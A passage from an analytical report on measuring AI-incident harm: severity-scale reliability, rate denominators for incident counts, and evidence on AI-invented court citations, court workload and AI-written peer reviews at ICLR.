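Using the same model every time makes the scores more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. A model could score every invented citation as a 1 and be wrong each time. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average across the tracker's five classification schemes, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet Haiku was among the three models that most clearly exceeded the human figure for severity.

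Raters can agree much better on narrower questions. Mengesha and colleagues asked people and a model whether incidents matched a specific topic. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, average kappa was 0.56 between two people and 0.69 between the model and a person. For harms from chatbots, it was 0.68 between two people and 0.81 between the model and a person. They warn that three or four raters per topic are too few to show that the model is as good as a person, and that one perfect score may mean a rater saw the model's answers.

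CSET's experience suggests that intangible harm causes much of the disagreement. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that an inconvenience, and others might call it emotional distress for the fans or the referee. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced such differences but did not remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. A more capable model could apply the anchors more carefully, but it could not determine which meaning of "undermining of democratic institutions" applies.

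### AI Harmonics

One response to these problems is to give up on levels of damage and rank the people affected. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, did this with 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. They put nine groups of people and organisations in order of how serious it is to harm them:

1. Artists and content creators
2. Subjects
3. Business
4. Investors
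5. Workers
6. Users
7. Vulnerable groups
8. Government and the public sector
9. The general public

For each type of harm, they calculated what share of the annotations concerned each group. They plotted the running total of these shares against the groups' ranks and took the area under the curve as a score from 0 to 1, called AIH. With nine groups, the area works out as:

AIH = (average rank − ½) ÷ 9

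If eight of ten annotations of damage to courts concerned the general public and two concerned the government, the average rank would be 8.8 and AIH would be 0.92. Reversing the order of the groups would change the average rank to 1.2 and AIH to 0.08, even though the incidents were the same.

Political and economic harm, the type that includes damage to public institutions, scored highest in the study, at 0.85. Physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention. But political harm comes first largely because it tends to affect the public and the government, which they had placed at the top of their ranking. The score doesn't measure how badly anyone was hurt, so a user killed by a self-driving car and a user bruised by one would both count as rank 6.

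Vei and colleagues present their order as an illustration that others can change, and they tested how much it matters. The ranking of harm types barely changed when they swapped up to five randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups or deleted a fifth of the annotations. These are mild tests, since a few such swaps usually leave the public near the top. When they tried the most extreme orders, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Their original order had put it almost at the maximum.

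They also argue that AIH needs only the order of the groups, not the distances between them. Because the method uses ranks, changing the public's number from 9 to 10 would make no difference. But averaging ranks treats every step as equal, so moving from artists to subjects counts as much as moving from vulnerable groups to the government. AIH is useful for showing who tends to bear each type of harm, but its severity scores mostly reflect the assumption about whose harm matters most.

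### Severity of interference with rights

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, approach the problem from European law. Lawyers traditionally ask whether somebody violated a right, while risk managers ask how likely and how severe a harm is. Malgieri and Santos treat interference with a right as a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and argue that assessors can and should measure where a case falls on it.

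They object that many existing methods define severity with vague or circular words such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude". The same objection applies to a scale whose second level is "significant to severe restrictions". They propose instead a list of separate parameters, some objective and some subjective, that cover effects on individuals, groups and society. An assessor can use the parameters to predict a system's effects, and a court can use them to judge what has already happened.

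Scoring each parameter separately makes it easier to see where assessors disagree. Two assessors of the flooded consultation might agree that five-sixths of the comments were false and that the agency could still correct its summary, but disagree about how much residents had lost. If they gave only overall scores of 1 and 3, nobody could tell where they differed. Deciding which of two cases deserves attention first also requires weighting the parameters, and the list doesn't include weights. Malgieri and Santos note that some business scholars think anything can be quantified, while many human rights scholars are reluctant to put numbers on rights at all.

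Procedural integrity could have more concrete anchors than "minor violations". For a court, level 1 might be a false document that staff catch before anyone relies on it, level 2 a false document that affects a decision the court later corrects, and level 3 one that affects a decision the court can no longer undo. Coders could apply these anchors by reading the case file, and they would probably agree more often than they do about democratic norms. Choosing the levels would still require a value judgment, but readers could see what that judgment was.

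### Harm spread across many incidents

MIT acknowledges that its scale misses damage that builds up across many incidents, and better anchors would not fix this. The tracker could give each of the 300 briefs with invented citations a score of 1 or 2, and no entry would show that judges had stopped trusting citations.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied them by hand to ten real cases. One criterion is whether the harm reaches level 4 on a five-level scale. One case was the use of the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Another was psychological harm from chatbots, where OpenAI had estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal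 thinking.

Neither case reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining scores across categories. Adding them would not help, because the levels are ordinal and don't determine how many 3s equal a 4. A committee could decide that three 3s count as a 4, but it would be judging the relative importance of dignity, mental health and democracy. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that putting such different harms on one scale always involves such judgments.

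They handled the images by grouping incidents with a shared cause and rating the group. They borrowed the idea from an EU law on digital resilience in finance, which requires firms to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause. They judged that images which might each score 2 or 3 reached 4 or 5 together. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the case never exceeded 3 against the scale's numerical descriptions. The discrepancy suggests that the higher score came from their own judgment of the whole pattern. The 300 briefs could also be grouped, but a rater would still need an anchor for a court system that has lost confidence in lawyers' citations.

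Grouping works less well for what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, which are harms that continue at a low level across a large population with no clear beginning or end. Responders would get constant alerts if such a harm always counted as serious, and would never act if it never counted. Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which expect some fraud and investigate when losses rise above a set level. A court system could do the same with invented citations by checking a sample of briefs each month and investigating if the share containing them rose from, say, 1% to 3%. The court would need to know how many briefs lawyers had filed, but it would not have to decide whether one invented citation scores a 1 or a 2.

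## Turning incident counts into rates

A court that checks a sample of briefs knows how many it has checked. An incident database has no such total, so its counts are hard to interpret even if every entry is correct. The number of incidents in a database each year is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as the number of briefs that lawyers write with AI. Harm per exposure is the share of those opportunities that result in harm. The share of harms that get recorded depends on everything between a harm and its entry in a database, including newspapers' preference for dramatic stories.

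### Why a count can double

Suppose a database records 100 briefs with fabricated citations in one year and 200 in the next. The table shows hypothetical figures for the first year and three possible explanations for the second year's count.

| | Briefs written with AI | Share with an invented citation | Briefs with an invented citation | Share recorded | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
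| Second year: more use, safer use, more reporting | 200,000 | 0.8% | 1,600 | 12.5% | 200 |
| Second year: more dangerous use | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year: much more reporting | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 40% | 200 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell which explanation is right. Under the first explanation, harm per use falls by a fifth while recorded incidents double. The courts still receive 600 more bad briefs than the year before, which adds to clerks' workload. A judge deciding how far to trust the next brief can use the share of briefs that are bad.

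*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a real increase in recorded AI incidents under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". Stanford's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper treats such increases as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. That may be true, but the counts alone can't show it, because AI use also grew enormously.

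*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, estimated AI incidents per unit of usage, a rate similar to road deaths per mile driven. Its incident index averaged four measures: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. Between 2023 and 2025 this index grew 3.8-fold, while an index of usage, which included user numbers and business spending, grew about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. The rate also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the measures.

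Leaving out some measures does not remove a bias that the remaining ones share. Trout and colleagues suspect that newspapers increasingly ignore AI failures as these failures become routine, which would make the ratio fall even if AI were no safer. The share of incidents that the index captures would have had to drop by 80% in two years to explain the whole fall. The companies' disclosures are biased in the opposite direction, because they rise when detection improves, as platforms' counts of closed accounts do.

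Harm per use can also be the wrong rate for an institution. If misuse grows fourfold while AI use grows twentyfold, misuse per use falls by 80%, but an agency that holds the same number of consultations every year could face four times as much misuse in each one.

Another possible denominator is the amount of news about AI. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using this share adjusts for journalists' growing interest in AI, but a wave of product launches would also lower it.

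### From a question to a trajectory

In *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (2026), later revised as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. They base this approach on epidemiology, where researchers often have to work with incomplete reports and an unknown number of people at risk.

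An analyst starts by writing a question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject, or who or what is at risk. O is the opportunity, which narrows the subject to those exposed. R is the risk event to count, and T is the period. For example, the analyst might ask, "Among self-driving cars that drive on American roads, how many crashes with injury or property damage occur per million miles in a calendar year?"

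The analyst then estimates the total harm and the exposure in two consecutive periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. Copy the figure from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Derive it from proxies, for instance by combining a chatbot's published user numbers with a survey of why people use it.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain.

Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding. They abstain when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. Incident databases can provide a lower bound for harm, and a language model searches them for entries that match the question. If either of the two periods being compared has fewer than three full matches, the software reports no trend from the database. Exposure has no such automatic lower bound, so analysts have to construct both ends of its range.

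Next, the analyst compares the trends in harm and exposure. Harm per exposure is rising if harm grows faster than exposure, and falling if it grows more slowly. The analyst then assigns the question to one of four trajectories, or marks it "unclassifiable" if either trend is unknown.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
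| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Targeted protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current strategy |

The final step is to simulate how far errors in the estimates could change the result. The analyst gives each estimate a margin of error, and the software calculates how probable each trajectory is within those margins.

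For self-driving cars, reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, which counts as a mitigating trajectory. Mengesha and colleagues' simulation, which allowed for errors of a factor of 1.1 in the crash figures and 1.5 in the mileage, gave a 91% probability that the trajectory was mitigating, 6.9% that it was unclassifiable and 2.1% that it was escalating.

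The small probability of escalating comes from cases where the mileage errors run in opposite directions. If the 2024 mileage estimate was too low by a factor of 1.5 and the 2025 estimate was too high by the same factor, the crash rate rose from 6.3 to 8.2. The probabilities are only as reliable as the margins of error, which the researchers estimated roughly.

### The self-harm case

Mengesha and colleagues also applied the method to chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. Their estimate of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while exposure rose from 4 million to 12 million. Harm per exposure therefore fell from 0.60 to 0.33, which makes the trajectory mitigating even though the number of harmful conversations increased.

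This result is less solid than the one for cars because the researchers built the harm estimate from the exposure estimate. If both exposure figures were twice as high, the harm figures would double too and the ratio would stay the same. The fall in the ratio mostly reflects what the researchers assumed about how often chatbots respond badly.

The April version of the paper had classified the self-harm case as escalating. It used matching news stories in the OECD monitor, which rose almost sevenfold, from 8 to 55. Its estimate of exposure was much broader, the number of Americans who use chatbots for emotional support, and rose by about 40%, from 64 million to 88 million. But the researchers noted that the low number of matches in 2024 probably reflected limited awareness of the problem. Changing the evidence was enough to move a question about the same harm from "urgent attention" to "close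 monitoring".

### When reporting biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a reporting bias cancels out if it stays about the same. For example, if a database records 10% of bad briefs in both years, an increase from 1,000 to 1,600 appears as 100 to 160. If it records only 1%, the increase appears as 10 to 16. The increase is 60% in every case, so an analyst doesn't need to know how much the database misses to measure the trend.

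The bias cancels only while the share of incidents recorded stays constant. In the first explanation in the table of briefs, that share rises from 10% to 12.5%. An analyst who assumed a constant share would divide 100 by 100,000 and 200 by 200,000, get the same rate, and conclude that AI use was as risky as before, although harm per use had fallen by a fifth.

Which incidents get reported can change even when the law requires reporting. The crash figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* changed on 16 June 2025, in the middle of the second period. The new rules set a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes and removed most duplicate reports. For example, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the operator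 of a self-driving car hit by another vehicle no longer has to report the crash if it causes less than $1,000 of damage and has no other serious consequences.

The new rules probably don't explain the whole fall in the crash rate. To do so, they would have had to remove about 740 reports, or 42% of what the 2025 total would otherwise have been, in little more than half a year. The rules could much more easily explain the fall in the April version of the paper, which estimated 78 million miles for 2024 and 156 million for 2025. In that version, the crash rate fell only from 6.7 to 6.3, and a 7% loss of reports would have been enough to produce that fall.

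News coverage is likely to be less stable than mandatory reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with collisions that companies had to report to California. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22. The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fall together perfectly. The paper also used each source separately to decide which of six phases the risk was in, such as "rapid expansion", and the results agreed little more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.06).

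If newspapers had covered a constant share of collisions, the two series should have moved together more closely. Some of the mismatch is noise, though, because one extra story makes a large difference in a month that would otherwise have none. Abraham and colleagues also found that raw counts were flat from December 2020 to November 2024 while incidents per million miles declined, although the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

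Reading the news reports was more informative than counting them. The reports alone showed roughly when Cruise expanded its self-driving service in California and when it withdrew, both of which changed the exposure. A researcher studying courts could similarly read reports of invented citations to find out when law firms in a state began using a new tool.

Small counts are hard to interpret even when reporting is stable. Suppose a search finds three matching incidents in one year and six in the next, which meets the minimum of three. If the underlying rate had not changed, at least six of the nine would still fall in the second year about a quarter of the time. If a database misses a harm completely, it records zero in both years, and no calculation can recover the trend. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge both limits and that reporting is often unstable.

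### Why misuse is harder to measure

Crash rates for self-driving cars can be calculated per mile because the cars log their miles whether or not they crash. For deliberate misuse, the equivalent of a mile is an attempt, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers do not declare their attempts and that failed ones usually go unseen. If recorded frauds double, fraudsters may have tried twice as often with the same success rate, or tried as often as before with twice the success rate. An institution would respond to more attempts by deterring fraudsters and to a higher success rate by improving its checks.

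The researchers could not use the method to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial organisations. They wanted to know how many of the organisations attacked had a data breach as a result. The AI Incident Database contained one full match for the first year and two for the second. The telecoms company Verizon's annual survey of security incidents was a better source. In that survey, breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Breaches among large organisations fell from 117 to 50, but the researchers attributed this to noise and to changes in who contributes data to Verizon.

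In Verizon's data on large organisations, breaches made up about 87% of incidents in the first year and 96% in the second. Attacks are unlikely to succeed that often. Mengesha and colleagues think that organisations deal with unsuccessful attacks internally, so the outside firms supplying Verizon's data mostly hear about the successful ones. No public source separated breaches that involved AI from other breaches.

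Deepfake investment scams were also labeled "unclassifiable", although they were labeled "escalating" in the April version. Mengesha and colleagues warn that people could use the "unclassifiable" label to justify doing nothing, when it may indicate a data gap worth closing.

A poor measure of exposure can hide such a gap. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the number of stars that users of the software site GitHub gave to eight open-source projects, with each star losing half its weight after two years. After adjusting for these stars and media attention, they found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. But stars measure interest in a tool, and one person with that tool could make a single fake or 10,000. The researchers accept that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

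### A question for the flooded consultation

The 10,000 false comments could fit this question: in each calendar year [T], how many of the public consultations [S] that accept comments online [O] publish a summary in which at least 5% of the comments are AI-written and under false names [R]?

Exposure is unusually easy to estimate here because agencies announce their consultations, so a researcher can count them. The number of consultations that were flooded is unknown. Suppose a country holds 500 such consultations a year and a newspaper has exposed one flood. Without further evidence, the number flooded could be anywhere from 1 to 500. That 500-fold range exceeds the limit of a factor of 100, so the analyst has to abstain. A single match in the database is also below the minimum of three.

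The rate also depends on whether the analyst counts comments or consultations. Suppose each of the 500 consultations receives 2,000 real comments. If someone sends 10,000 false comments to one consultation, 1% of all comments are false and 0.2% of consultations are affected. If the sender spreads them over 50 consultations, 1% of comments are still false, but 10% of consultations now exceed the 5% threshold. An analyst who counted only comments would see no difference between the two cases.

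Neither version of the question counts floods that staff catch before publishing a summary, so the rate could fall because there were fewer attempts or because checks improved. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two sources for diffuse harms. Data from AI providers could help to estimate attempts, and a survey of the people named as commenters could reveal false names, though not whether AI wrote the comments.

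An auditor could survey commenters in 100 randomly chosen consultations each year. If none were flooded, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the true share was below 3%, which is narrow enough for the analyst to report a level of harm rather than abstain. Detecting a trend would take much more work, because if floods doubled from one consultation in 200 to one in 100, the auditor would probably find no more than one flooded consultation in either year's sample.

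## Measuring damage to courts, peer review and public consultation

An auditor can learn a lot about damage to a procedure from its files, without asking anyone whether they trust it. Four quantities are especially useful:

- the share of inputs that are false or carry the name of somebody who did not write them
- the total number of inputs
- the time people spend checking inputs
- the number of errors that reach a decision

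The share of false inputs, five-sixths in the invented consultation, is the most direct measure of procedural integrity. The number of inputs is not a harm in itself, since honest letters also add to it, but it can exceed what people are able to read. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped taking submissions after language models helped push them to five times the usual number. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, cite this as a warning for American federal courts, which cannot simply stop taking cases.

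The time an institution spends checking material to keep out falsehoods can rise while its decisions stay as sound as before. Errors that reach a decision are the most direct sign that the institution has become less able to do its job. They are also the hardest to count, because people usually correct the errors they notice.

### The cost of checking

Suppose clerks take a quick look at every input and investigate any that seem suspicious. The time they need is:

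hours = N × [s + v × (p × c + (1 − p) × f)] ÷ 60

Clerks receive N inputs, of which a share p are false. A quick look takes s minutes and an investigation takes v minutes. The quick look catches a share c of the false inputs and wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones, so N × p × (1 − c) false inputs get past the clerks.

Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs a month, and 2% of them cite a decision that doesn't exist. A quick check takes six minutes per brief, catches 90% of those with fake citations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. An investigation takes an hour.

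| | False briefs | Briefs flagged | Hours of checking | False briefs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 67 | 167 | 2 |
| Twice the share of false briefs | 40 | 84 | 184 | 4 |
| Twice as many briefs | 40 | 134 | 334 | 4 |
| Software takes the quick look | 20 | 67 | 67 | 2 |

Doubling the share of false briefs adds only 10% to the clerks' work, while doubling the number of briefs doubles it. Most of this work comes from checking honest briefs, and the clerks would still spend 150 hours a month on checks if every lawyer were honest. A court that counted only the hours spent investigating false briefs would report 18 hours and miss nearly nine-tenths of the work.

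### Charlotin's database of court decisions

The best-known count of false material in courts is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. It covers decisions in cases where generative AI made up material, usually citations. To be included, a decision must find or imply that somebody relied on such material, so one party's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions that discuss an unconfirmed allegation of AI use, and calls this a judgment call.

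Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database contained 712 decisions in late December 2025. By 17 May 2026 it contained 1,455. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest total, 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

These counts cover only cases in which a false filing was detected. Before a brief can enter the database, somebody must look up the citation, the judge must think the problem worth discussing in a decision, and Charlotin must find that decision through a referral, a search or automated extraction. The database misses a case if the judge ignores a bad citation and rules on other grounds. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Charlotin also warns that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

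Other counts use different rules. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected as well as confirmed ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Some of those cases involved AI-generated witness statements, not false citations. The two totals cover different periods and problems, so the gap between them is not evidence that the courts are getting better or worse.

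### Are invented citations becoming rarer?

Charlotin's figures for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools explain most of the decline.

The recent figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He added 879 cases to the database between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures imply only about 700 decisions from that period. If both counts cover the whole database, about 180 of the additions were older decisions. Judges, like newspapers, may also have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that in April Charlotin still described the problem as accelerating, with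 ten cases from ten courts on a single day.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested the models directly in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* They gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the error rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Later models may well have improved, as Charlotin thinks. They also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones, so each document takes longer to check even if the error rate stays the same.

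Charlotin concludes that invented citations are not a major problem, since there aren't that many cases. Judges quoted by Bloomberg Government complain that the issue distracts them from the merits of disputes. Both could be right, because a few thousand detected cases are a tiny part of the world's litigation, but a judge who has read about them may now look up the citations in every brief.

### Carelessness and deception

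Most people in the database seem to have been careless rather than dishonest, so few of these cases would count as misuse. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to October 2025. About 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or had up to 25 lawyers. In many of the cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can make things up. Another 160 American cases involved people who represented themselves.

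*Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, began as carelessness and became deception. In 2023 two lawyers who had used ChatGPT for research cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. This is one of 2,334 cases in the database, and only someone who reads the decision can tell when the deception began.

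An English police officer investigating a serious assault gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in the case and asked for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, but it refused the offender's application to challenge a four-year sentence. The police took the officer off frontline duty. Bot Mutiny describes the case, citing a report in the *Guardian*.

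A clerk could not have caught this statement by looking up citations. Evidence from courts generally has this weakness. Anyone with a legal database can find the mistakes that careless lawyers leave, but someone who sets out to deceive a court has every reason to check the citations first. Counts of invented cases therefore probably understate deliberate misuse more than they understate carelessness.

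Sanctions don't measure the damage either, because judges expect more of lawyers than of people who represent themselves. Citing the same invented decision can bring one person a large penalty and another only a warning. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in penalties and costs, possibly a record, according to OPB. Entries from late May 2026 in Charlotin's database are mostly warnings to people without lawyers, along with one penalty of $1,000.

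### The workload of American courts

Shah and Levy studied the workload of the federal courts directly, using records of more than 4.5 million civil cases and 46 million docket entries. A docket entry is a line in a court's record of a case that notes, for example, a motion, response, order or hearing date. They left out cases brought by prisoners.

| | Before capable AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which someone had no lawyer | About 11% | 16.8% |
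| Number of those cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Entries in such a case in its first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Entries in a case with lawyers in its first 180 days | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Total entries per court from cases without lawyers rose by 158%, because there were about 87% more cases and 38% more entries per case. But the share of cases that finished within 180 days hardly changed.

All of these figures are observed, but Shah and Levy only infer that judges and clerks have more work. The inference is reasonable, but docket entries do not measure hours worked. A clerk might deal with a routine notice in a minute and spend a day on a motion, and Shah and Levy did not time either.

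The claim that AI caused the rise is also an inference. Shah and Levy point out that the rise was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is writing a clear complaint. Filings barely rose in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. In all but six states, filings without a lawyer in 2025 exceeded the highest figure for any year from 2005 to 2022. The researchers also ran Pangram's AI detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Shah and Levy say this pattern is hard to explain without AI, but that they have not identified a causal effect.

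Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew. In 2025 federal agencies dropped many consumer and civil rights cases, which left people to sue on their own. The response adds that filings without a lawyer also rose from 10% to 14% of the total after the 2008 financial crisis, which makes the earlier period look less stable than Shah and Levy suggest. Debt could explain why consumer cases grew and patent cases did not, but it explains less well why both lawyers and people without lawyers began to file more documents per case.

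Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, and newer evidence supports its caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, so a detector has little with which to distinguish AI drafting from human drafting. The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors with cases from Charlotin's database, because an invented citation shows that somebody used AI. They estimated that more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined had signs of AI drafting.

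The Stanford researchers found that Pangram's detector and a similar one either missed AI text in court filings or needed extensive tuning. Since Pangram flagged only one complaint from before ChatGPT, Shah and Levy's 18% is more likely to be too low than too high. Their sample is another reason to think so, because it over-represents complaints filed by lawyers, although Georgetown Law describes it as filings by people without lawyers.

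These percentages measure how much people use AI and how much they file, not what share of the inputs is false. A tenant's true complaint about a broken boiler counts as AI text if a chatbot drafted it, but a dishonest complaint that a person typed does not.

State courts handle over 90% of American civil cases, but their data are weaker. New civil cases in these courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Contract disputes drove the increase, and a researcher at the National Center for State Courts said administrators don't know whether AI is responsible.

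### Errors that reach a decision

In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued orders that misquoted the law or attributed false quotations to people in the case. Both later admitted their staff had drafted the orders with AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a lawyer in the New Jersey case wrote to Neals to point out the errors and said other litigants had already cited the opinion as precedent. In a Georgia divorce case, the trial court adopted an order that one side's lawyer had drafted, including its invented citations. In Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, a legal expert said more such cases are likely.

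These cases show that false material can get all the way through a court, but not how often it does. In the New Jersey case, a lawyer who knew the dispute read the order and objected, but an error that suited both sides might have drawn no objection.

Both federal judges changed their procedures. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Neals banned law clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and added several levels of review. The extra review will have increased the time their offices spend checking drafts, which an auditor who looked only at hours would count as a deterioration.

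Software could make both the checks and the audits cheaper. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 excerpts, mostly from briefs filed before AI was widely used, and inserted five kinds of false citations. They let OpenAI's GPT-5 search legal databases and the web before it answered.

| Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% |
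| A real case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure is low mainly because free legal databases often lack the official page numbers. The software also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. An auditor should expect some errors in any sample, and should run the same check on decisions from before 2022 to learn how many errors are normal. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen orders a year would produce a real error rate, which no court system seems to have.

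### AI-written reviews at a scientific conference

Peer review is unusually easy to study at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, because ICLR publishes its reviews online. In November 2025, Pangram analysed the reviews for the 2026 conference. It classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*).

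Pangram used a detector called EditLens, which labels text as fully human, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated. To measure its errors, the company ran it on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It wrongly labelled about one review in 1,000 as lightly edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated.

Pangram sells the detector, so it gains from a striking result. But an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce only about eight false alarms among ICLR's 76,139 reviews, so false alarms on reviews written without AI cannot explain the 21%. The evidence is weaker that EditLens can distinguish heavy editing from full generation. No reviewer in 2022 had used a chatbot to polish a review, so reviews from that year cannot be used to measure how often EditLens mistakes polished human work for a machine's. The distinction matters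 because ICLR let reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar, while a wholly AI-written review could break its code of ethics.

Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores, and inferred that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers. But hurried reviewers might be both more generous and more likely to use a chatbot. A fairer test would compare the AI-written and human-written reviews of the same paper.

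The effect on decisions is unknown. ICLR collected about four reviews for each submission. If AI wrote 21% of the reviews and these were spread randomly across submissions, about 61% of submissions would have received at least one AI-written review, but only about 20% two or more. A single generous AI-written review may change little when three people have read the paper properly.

According to its organisers' retrospective, ICLR adapted by running two detectors on every review. The organisers told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a group of papers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. The chairs treated a flag as one sign of low quality, not as proof of misconduct. Reviewers whom chairs repeatedly report for poor reviews will lose their place in the pool.

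The organisers treated false references more strictly, since it is much easier to prove that a reference doesn't exist than that AI wrote a paper. Their software extracted each paper's references and looked them up in databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined every flagged paper. The organisers then rejected all papers with confirmed false references and let the authors appeal. In terms of the formula, f was high, which increased v for the volunteers. ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for breaking rules of all kinds, and false references partly explain why the number was higher than in past years.

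### AI-written papers

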